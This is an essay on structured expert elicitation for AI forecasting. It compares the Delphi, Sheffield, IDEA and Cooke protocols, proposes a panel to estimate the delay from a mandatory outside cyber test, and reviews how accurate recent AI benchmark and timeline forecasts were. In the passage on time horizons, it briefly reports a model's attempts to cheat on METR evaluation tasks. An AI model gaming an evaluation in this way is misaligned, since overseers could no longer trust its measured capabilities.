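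The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. The two worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments there, so Hubinger's estimate isn't fully independent evidence. Hubinger did add detail, though, by also judging current models to be low-risk.

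David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). Robinson worked at a different company and had seen different things. But the complaint was about how OpenAI operates, and someone could accept all of it and still think extinction very unlikely. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio had been warning about AI for years, so anyone who knew that learned little about the size of the danger from another warning.

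In September, Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown, and Axios reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. All four lead competing AI companies, so their agreement is useful evidence about whether a joint slowdown is possible. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, since three of them were responding to a proposal that was already public.

Speaking after someone else is not enough reason to dismiss a person's view, because a resignation can prompt people to reveal opinions they formed separately years earlier. Their statements would then come close together in time without their errors being correlated. A reporter could check for this by asking each person when they reached their view, what persuaded them, and whether they had written it down before the resignation.

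### Colleagues who still disagree

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This shouldn't happen if shared sources determine what people think, so it is good evidence against the crudest version of the worry, that a whole field repeats one person's opinion.

Open disagreement rules out an $r$ close to 1, but it doesn't show that $r$ is small. Suppose colleagues' individual errors give their dates a standard deviation of 30 years, which is a very wide disagreement. Suppose they also rely on a common assumption that could easily put all of them off by 20 years in the same direction. Then $r$ is $20^2/(20^2+30^2)$, or about 0.31, and thousands of them would still count as only about three independent experts.

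Disagreement is more useful when it shows organizers where to look for respondents. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each of two camps and zero between them, any number of people recruited from those camps are worth at most 3.3 independent experts. Four people from each of three such camps are worth 4.3. Those twelve people can therefore be more informative than thousands from only two camps, provided that the third camp isn't much less accurate than the other two.

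### The case for deferring

Deferring is often sensible. Clarke says most people don't have time to form their own views about timelines. Suppose an expert's typical error is 10 years and a newcomer's is 30, and the errors are unrelated. If the newcomer averages the two forecasts, the typical error is about 16 years. Copying the expert cuts it to 10. The best mixture gives the newcomer's own view a weight of only 10% and is barely better than copying. Becker's equal networks improved in much the same way, with inaccurate people revising their estimates more than accurate ones.

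Deferring to others is good for newcomers, but it makes a poll less reliable if the poll later counts their answers as independent. People can avoid this problem by acting on the view that includes deference and giving surveys the view they would hold without it. Anonymous rounds of questioning are another remedy.

The argument assumes that people can tell who knows more. The students in Zurich could check their answers after the fifth round, but nobody has a record of correct predictions about when AGI will arrive. People may therefore defer to whoever writes most clearly or works at the most impressive organization. One advantage of a published model like Cotra's over a famous name is that a skeptical reader can change an assumption and see how the predicted date changes.

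### Do three forecasting methods count as three?

Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that the consistency of this shift across "independent methods strengthens the signal".

A survey can go wrong because of its wording, a market because traders' money is tied up for decades, and a computing model because nobody knows how much computation the brain does. An error in one method needn't affect the others, so agreement between the three is stronger evidence than agreement between three surveys. Looking at how estimates change over time also removes any constant bias.

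Surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models share many influences. Prediction markets often move quickly after major AI releases, and survey respondents hear about the same releases. Sarma and colleagues say that models such as Biological Anchors are shaping expectations across research, industry and government, which are the expectations that surveys and markets record. They also warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If the errors of the three methods had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, together they would provide as much information as about 1.9 independent methods. With a correlation of 0.6, that number would fall to about 1.4.

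The report's further support for the claim is weaker. It cites an "independent European policy assessment" that reviewed "the same evidence" and found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. That assessment, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) by Negele and colleagues, was also published by RAND. A second team can catch errors in how the first team read the evidence, but not errors in the evidence itself. The report also treats company spending on AI as a signal, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the biggest spenders are often the companies making the boldest forecasts, so spending and forecasts don't confirm each other independently.

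The methods' estimates also agree only in direction. The 2023 survey gives 2047 for its milestone, Metaculus gave about 2033 for an easier milestone in early 2026, and updated computing models give about 2030. Different definitions explain some of the 17-year gap, but planners can't treat the three estimates as confirming a single date.

The shift toward earlier dates is probably a reasonable response to real progress in AI. A planner who already knows about that progress should be only slightly more confident after learning that three methods responded to it. To test independence more fairly, one group could forecast from economic data without seeing the computing models, another could build a computing model without seeing any published timelines, and both could register their dates before comparing them.

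## What structured elicitation protocols prescribe

Making forecasters write down their numbers before they compare them is an old precaution. Since the 1960s, analysts have built it into complete procedures, called structured elicitation protocols, for decisions that can't wait for better data. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) gives instructions for three: Delphi, the Sheffield method and Cooke's method. A newer protocol, IDEA, combines elements of all three.

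| | Delphi | Sheffield | IDEA | Cooke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do experts discuss their estimates? | Only anonymously, through the organizers | Yes, in a meeting | Yes, between two private estimates | No |
| Private estimates per expert | Two or more | One | Two | One |
| Final answer | Equally weighted combination | Distribution the group agrees on | Combination of the second estimates | Combination weighted by test scores |

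Modern elicitation protocols ask experts for a range as well as a best guess. Experts often give the range as quantiles. An expert's 5% quantile is the number that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below.

The examples below use an invented panel of 12 experts, who estimate how many weeks an outside safety test of a new AI model would take. Their best guesses are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 52 weeks.

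### Delphi

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial of the Delphi method at RAND. The trial used a series of questionnaires, with feedback in between, to seek the most reliable consensus a group could reach. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists the method's basic features: nobody learns who gave which answer, the organizers usually give participants a statistical summary after each round, and a statistic represents the group's opinion.

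*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. After each round, the organizers calculate the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. For the invented panel that range is 4 to 11 weeks, so they would invite the experts who said 2, 3, 12, 20 and 52 to do so. The expert who said 52 may be the only one who knows that every suitable laboratory has a waiting list.

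Anonymity protects against the influence of status, because a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without being identified. It doesn't stop people from moving toward the middle without good reason. Dalkey found that the spread of answers usually shrank from round to round, and the Zurich experiment with students showed that this can happen without the group becoming more accurate. Helmer-Hirschberg's rule encourages this, since moving into the middle half takes less work than writing a defense of an answer outside it. Asking everyone for reasons, as EFSA recommends, removes that incentive.

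Experts also drop out of Delphi studies. EFSA calls non-response common in Delphi and notes that organizers can't see how much time or care experts put into their answers. If the experts who estimated 20 and 52 weeks got tired of defending their answers and left, the highest estimate would fall to 12 weeks even though nobody had changed their mind. A Delphi report should therefore include the last answers of those who left.

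### The Sheffield method

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield created SHELF, a free package of forms and software for running elicitation workshops. In *SHELF*, Gosling (2018) describes a process in which a group shares information under a facilitator's guidance until it reaches a consensus. Before the workshop, everyone receives the same file of evidence and can add to it. At the workshop, participants first practice on a quantity only the facilitator knows, such as the height of a mountain.

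Each expert then privately writes down estimates, including a median and quartiles. EFSA suggests checking these with imaginary bets. For example, an expert whose median is six weeks and whose lower quartile is four should be equally happy with a bet that wins a prize if the test takes less than four weeks and one that wins the same prize if it takes between four and six. An expert who prefers the first bet should lower the quartile.

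The facilitator shows the private distributions to the group, which discusses why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on a single set of "RIO" judgments, which describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion (O'Hagan 2023, *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*). The experts can still disagree about the answer themselves. Suppose five experts expect six weeks and three expect 20 because they doubt that a laboratory will be free. The average is about 11 weeks, which nobody believes. The group could agree that an observer would put 60% near six weeks and 40% near 20.

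Private estimates keep the first speaker from anchoring everyone else's estimates. Discussion lets experts pool their knowledge, but groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. EFSA reports that information known to just one member usually comes up only after the group has exhausted the shared material, so the facilitator should allow plenty of time and ask each person about their own specialty.

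This takes at least a day for a single quantity, and EFSA advises having no more than six to eight experts. It also leaves the final step open to social pressure, because the group agrees on the RIO distribution face to face. An expert who still disagrees may give way late in the day so that the meeting can end.

When EFSA wrote its guidance, there was no published evidence on the Sheffield method's accuracy, partly because Sheffield workshops don't use test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) has since compared it with equal weights and Cooke's method, but the data came from an elicitation for one clinical trial, which is too little to rank the three.

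### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the protocol Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, organizers recruit a diverse group, and each expert studies the problem alone and sends in a private estimate. The experts then see the group's results and discuss them with a facilitator. Each makes a second anonymous estimate, and the organizers combine the second estimates.

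To elicit a quantity under IDEA, organizers ask each expert for four things in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the extremes first keeps people from fixing on a best guess and then adding a little on each side. Because experts report different confidence levels, organizers rescale the ranges to a common level before combining them. If an expert gives a range of 4 to 12 weeks with a best guess of 6 and 70% confidence, multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70 gives a 90% range of about 3.4 to 13.7 weeks.

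IDEA differs from Sheffield mainly in its private second estimate. An expert who believes in the waiting list can say nothing more in the discussion and still write down 52, so the spread of the final estimates shows how much disagreement remained. It can't show whether people changed their estimates because of a good argument or because they saw the group's average.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They recruited 76 people with varying expertise, randomly assigned them to eight groups and collected their answers remotely. They report that the protocol improved the quality of the judgments. But all eight groups used it, so the study can't show whether IDEA does better than Delphi or a Sheffield workshop.

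### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do better on seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. Experts answer these in addition to the question of interest. For an AI panel, seed questions could include past forecasting questions about AI progress whose answers are now known. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) calls for at least ten seed questions for each discipline on the panel.

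For every seed question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest quantile, and 5% above that. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the observed shares $s_i$. The relative information measures how far apart they are:

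$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

With $N$ questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $2N \cdot I(s,p)$. (There are three degrees of freedom because the four shares have to add up to 100%.) Here are three experts who each answered ten questions:

| Observed shares | $I(s,p)$ | $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ | Calibration score |
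| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% | 0.311 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 30%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

For the expert in the middle row, $I$ is 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45), or 0.311. Nobody can match the expected shares exactly on ten questions, so the highest possible score is 0.83. Excessive caution also lowers the score. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, would score 0.55.

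*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes the score as a p-value. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, not the probability that the expert being scored is well calibrated.

Ten questions are a noisy test. The experts scoring 0.83 and 0.10 differ by only two answers. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time has about a 38% chance of missing at most two out of ten. More questions help a lot. If each expert's proportions stayed the same over 20 questions, the scores would be 0.62 and 0.006.

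Calibration alone would reward people for giving ranges so wide that they say nothing, so Cooke's method also scores information. The organizers set a scale for each question that covers all the experts' quantiles, plus a margin. If $r_i$ is the fraction of the scale that lies in an expert's $i$-th range, the information score for the question is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

and the expert's overall score is the average across questions. Take a scale from 0 to 100 weeks. Ann's quantiles of 10, 20 and 40 weeks score 0.88, while Bob's wider 10, 30 and 70 score 0.29.

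Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores are multiplied to give an overall score, which determines the expert's weight. If Ann and Bob have those information scores on average, and calibration scores of 0.10 and 0.83, their overall scores are 0.089 and 0.243. Ann gets 27% of the weight and Bob 73%. Ann's answers are three times as informative, but Bob's better calibration outweighs that. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight.

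Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions addresses overconfidence, which the other protocols mostly leave to training. It also gives no extra weight to fame. According to EFSA, the scoring should encourage experts to state their true opinions, but that holds only for questions somebody can score. A company employee could earn a high weight by answering honestly about past release dates, then exaggerate what a proposed rule would cost, and the seed questions would not reveal the exaggeration.

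### How much do the weights help?

Any weighting method would look good if it were tested on the same questions used to set the weights. A fairer test is to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, test the weighted combination on the remaining 20%, and repeat this for every possible split, of which there are 45 with ten seed questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) documents the data for such a test on 33 studies carried out after 2006. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

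That is good evidence that the weights help, but it doesn't show how much. The test also scored each combination on calibration multiplied by information, the same quantity Cooke's weights are based on.

Combinations can also be judged by how close their medians come to the truth. A draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), covering 49 studies, reports that performance weights improve on a simple average of the experts' medians by 43%, and equal weights by 29%. So two-thirds of the 43% gain comes from combining whole distributions before taking a median, which means that one extreme guess, like the 52 weeks in the invented panel, has little effect. If the percentages are reductions in error, performance weights remove about a fifth of the error left by equal weights.

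EFSA concluded in 2014 that performance weighting appears to beat equal weighting when suitable seed questions exist. Supporters of Delphi typically doubt that unequal weights are worthwhile and prefer the more democratic average. The disagreement is partly about how much work seed questions take to write and partly about their relevance, since a person who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into 2045. Cooke took part in both of these analyses, so a replication by skeptics would be welcome.

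*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that the recommendations for almost every choice of method lack empirical evidence. It recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in statistics, and asking them about things they might observe directly.

### Morgan's warnings

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, explained when to use elicitation and when not to in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on that paper, Morgan says that elicitation makes sense when a decision has to be made before the research can be done, but that it is not a cheap substitute for doing the research.

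It also needs people who can predict the outcome being asked about, and knowing a great deal about a subject doesn't guarantee that. Morgan grows more doubtful the further a question moves from natural science toward the behavior of individuals and societies. EFSA links predictive skill to feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, and some studies have found their short-term forecasts well calibrated. Life insurance underwriters wait years to learn whether a customer makes a claim, and their judgments were about as biased as those of students with no training in the job. EFSA also expects experts to find the success of a new technology hard to predict, because they have only loose analogies to work from.

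Most strategic cruxes about AI are poor candidates for structured elicitation by both tests. The date of AGI depends on investment and politics as well as engineering, and no one has had feedback on a forecast of it. The duration of a particular kind of safety test is a better candidate, because some people have run such tests and know how long they took.

Morgan also insists on numerical probabilities. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to words such as "likely", the lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied among members by a factor of ten thousand, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". A report that experts consider an AI catastrophe "unlikely" is ambiguous in the same way.

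Even when people give numbers, their ranges are usually too narrow. For more than two decades, physicists' recommended values for the speed of light had error bars that excluded today's figure. Morgan counters this by pressing experts to think of cases outside their range. In one example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers missing a flight when it took 60, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last. He also likes to bring along a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result, but more often they have a reason for distrusting it, which is worth recording.

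Morgan disagrees with all four protocols about the final step. He would generally rather display the range of expert judgment than combine it, because when experts have different models of how the world works, the combined answer may represent nobody's view. Combining answers is especially risky when they feed into a further calculation. If one expert expects 1,000 cyberattacks with a 1% success rate and another expects 100 with a 10% success rate, both expect ten successful attacks. But averaging their inputs first gives 550 attacks with a 5.5% success rate, or about 30 successes.

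### Choosing the panel

None of these protocols can correct for a badly chosen panel. If all 12 experts had taken the same wrong figure from the same report, a Delphi panel would converge on it, a Sheffield group would agree to it, and Cooke's method would only give different weights to the same wrong answer.

EFSA chooses experts by starting from the question. Organizers draw up a table with the kinds of knowledge needed in the rows and the kinds of people who might have it in the columns, then look for someone to fill each important cell. In its worked example, the question is how much a bacterium will multiply in a food shipment between the border and the customer. A logistics scheduler, a public health professor, a border inspector and a food company inspector give estimates. A microbiologist and a food scientist supply facts but no estimates, because the answer depends mostly on how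 people handle the food. On a question about the cost of an AI safety rule, a machine learning professor may similarly belong among the advisers.

EFSA suggests finding experts by "snowballing", or asking each expert to recommend others. It warns that people tend to recommend those who share their background and opinions, so it also recommends asking for "counter-experts", people known to hold opposing views. Field and colleagues did something like this for their interviews with AI researchers. The panel should include varied interests as well as varied opinions. If a known view is still missing, the facilitator should ask the panel to consider it, and the report should record the gap.

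Training and experience should count for more than rank or media presence. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman say that studies routinely find highly regarded experts no better than novices at making judgments. EFSA describes a study of dams in which engineers generally did better than academics on the seed questions, perhaps because the engineers had more practical experience.

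EFSA cites one recommendation that panels have at least five experts and another that they have 8 to 15. The second came from a researcher who had run more than 20 panels and found that adding people beyond that range made little difference. This fits with how the effective number of experts barely rises with panel size when their errors are correlated.

EFSA prefers a neutral outsider to run the sessions when a question is contentious. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports on courses that teach EFSA's methods to staff and to experts from EU countries. As far as is publicly known, no regulator has a comparable training program for AI policy.

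### A design for one control cost

Organizers could apply these protocols to the cost of keeping AI under control, which experts have hardly estimated in any formal way. The example here covers one hypothetical requirement: before releasing a new flagship model in the US, a developer must let an outside team of ten people test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and must wait for their report.

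| Step | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Define a measurable quantity and try out the question | EFSA and Morgan |
| Map the relevant expertise and opposed views | EFSA |
| Ask invitees what they read and who trained them | Adaptation, to detect shared sources |
| Randomize the wording | Adaptation, from survey experiments |
| Collect private estimates before any discussion | Sheffield and IDEA |
| Discuss, then estimate again in private | IDEA |
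| Report the spread | Morgan |
| Report who declined, by group | Adaptation, from survey practice |

It is better to split the delay a rule would cause into two parts and ask about each. "How much would this rule cost?" is too vague, and "How long would this rule delay the release?" requires a comparison with a world without the rule, which nobody will observe. The first part, $T$, is the number of days from handover to report, and the second, $S$, is the number of days the developer would have spent on its own final checks anyway. The two can run side by side, so the delay is $T - S$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. Testers know most about $T$ and developers about $S$.

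The split also shows why ranges are necessary. Suppose $S$ is 50 days and $T$ is equally likely to be 20 or 80 days. The delay is then equally likely to be zero or 30 days, so it averages 15 days. Using only the average of $T$, which is also 50 days, would suggest no delay.

The question has to specify every condition that could change the answer, including the size of the team, its access to the model and what happens if the model fails. A trial run with two or three people can reveal conditions the organizers missed.

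The rows of the table for choosing the panel would include how long hacking tests take, what developers do in the last weeks before a release, and how regulators enforce deadlines. The columns would be developers' release staff, outside testers, government evaluators, and people who have run compulsory testing in an industry such as aviation. Each invitee would name someone who disagrees with them about the cost.

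EFSA tells organizers to check whether experts need their employer's permission to take part. At AI companies, this requirement creates a selection effect, because a company that opposes a proposed rule can decide which of its staff are consulted about it. Organizers should ask for individuals by role and record every refusal of permission.

The standard protocols refine a single wording of each question. AI forecasts depend so much on question format that two formats are worth trying. Half the experts could estimate how many days testing will take at stated probabilities, and the other half could estimate the probability that it takes more than 30, 60 or 120 days.

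A panel of 16 is too small for this comparison, however. With eight people per version, the averages have to differ by about one standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance. Running the same comparison beforehand on 400 software testers would lower that threshold to about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the second round, each panelist can then answer in both formats and resolve any contradiction between their two answers.

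Each expert answers IDEA's four questions alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then shows the results without names, asks each person about their specialty, and gives the highest and lowest estimates as much time as the middle ones. Everyone then estimates again in private. If the organizers can find at least ten past tests whose length they can verify, they will use those as seed questions, and the report can show performance-weighted results next to equally weighted ones.

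Suppose the organizers invite 24 people, 16 agree, and the middle half of their estimates of $T$ runs from 20 to 75 days before discussion and from 25 to 60 days afterward. The organizers should report both ranges, because discussion may have narrowed the estimates without making them more accurate. They should also report each group's estimates separately. If developers' staff say about 70 days and outside testers say about 30, a combined figure of 45 would hide the difference between the groups, which is the most useful finding.

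Suppose six of the eight who declined work for developers. The organizers can't know what the eight would have answered, but they can calculate how far those answers could have moved the median. If all eight would have answered higher than everybody else, the median for all 24 would be the average of the 12th and 13th of the 16 answers, counting from the lowest. If all eight would have answered lower, it would be the average of the 4th and 5th. Those two averages are the ends of the middle half of the 16 answers, so the median for everyone invited lies between 20 and 75 days. The organizers could narrow that range considerably by emailing each of the eight to ask for a single number and their reason for declining.

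## What past forecasts of AI progress say about whose answers to trust

Cooke's weights require seed questions, and AI research produces possible ones every month. Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, so an expert can predict next year's best score and later check how close the prediction was. Several organizations have scored forecasts like this. The results help show who understands the pace of AI progress. Some people also use them to decide whom to believe about catastrophe, but that requires a further argument.

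### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, staff scored the 38 questions (out of 172) whose answers were known by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

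| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, a reader who started out undecided about which group understood AI better could multiply the four ratios and would then favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly. If they are effectively one question, the geometric mean of the ratios is a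 fairer figure, and the reader would favor the experts by only 2.8 to 1. Cooke's calibration score has the same weakness because it treats seed questions as independent. Ten questions about benchmark scores from the same year may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

In climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields but were more accurate only in AI. Some of their advantage in AI may come from a general tendency to expect a lot from technology, which happened to be right in that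 field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat extending the trend.

### Volunteers' forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030.

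| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

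These medians are mostly good, given how much the scores changed in a year. The OSWorld median at first seemed to be off by only 6.3 points, but the error doubled when Epoch AI corrected the outcome after publication.

The volunteers did worse on questions about revenue and public opinion than on questions about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. A question about AI persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework.

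People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people with longer timelines. Their forecasts were very slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI explains how this can happen by comparing Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree about how strongly a high benchmark score indicates that human-level AI is near. Two people can therefore predict the same score and still expect AGI decades apart, so scoring more benchmark forecasts won't show whose timeline is more accurate.

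### The panel on coding and task length

In November and December 2025, LEAP's members forecast AI scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

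A reader objected that this meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI could already solve. The objection has some force, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time, and with many models competing for the record, one of them is more likely to get lucky. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the record was 53% by the end of 2025, which luck can't explain.

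The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In the spring 2026 survey, the median forecast for the end of the year, at 80% success, was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That figure was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

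METR's newest figures are for 50% success, so they don't directly test the forecast of the 80% horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in early October and will reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the median expert's forecast. The same experts had expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the public had expected that in 2037.

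Time horizons are awkward seed questions, though, because the published value depends on METR's methods as well as on the AI. METR (2026) found that one model's result depended heavily on how its staff treated the model's attempts to cheat. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. That increase would raise May's 3.1 hours to between 4.0 and 4.6, above the experts' forecast, without any change in the AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so organizers would do better to ask how fast the horizon will grow than how long it will be.

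Tenfold increases in AI time horizons aren't all equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Someone who correctly predicted an early tenfold increase may therefore have predicted an easy one.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

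In October 2026, Todd, a writer and member of the LEAP panel, reviewed the previous 18 months of AI forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own record fits the general pattern. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says his forecast was too low because it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also says he hadn't appreciated that on this kind of benchmark a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

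Months earlier, AI Digest's volunteers had predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, so a self-selected crowd of newsletter readers beat a carefully assembled panel on this question. Selection can make a sample more accurate if it happens to favor people who know more.

Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though he had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, as late as summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere fail.

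However, "almost everyone" underestimated progress only on some subjects. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. He also forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too optimistic.

How accurate company leaders look depends on which of their statements are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the most prominent public predictions, and by August only one of the five settled ones had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Todd says that what the leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction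 that comes true a year late is a small error by Todd's standard and a complete miss by the Ledger's.

### From short-range accuracy to long-range trust

Nine of the 11 skeptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk were superforecasters, and superforecasters have since done badly on AI benchmarks. It is tempting to conclude that the concerned camp is probably right about catastrophe. The argument goes like this:

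1. One group has predicted a few years of AI progress more accurately than another.
2. It did so because it understands AI better, and not through luck or a general tendency to expect rapid change.
3. People who understand AI better in this way also judge its long-range effects better.
4. So the more accurate group deserves more trust about those effects.

The 2022 tournament supports the first premise. The climate results cast some doubt on the second. The third premise, which connects benchmarks to catastrophe, has almost no direct evidence behind it because nobody has yet scored a forecast about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A benchmark score is a proxy of this kind, and it is unclear which outcomes it tracks.

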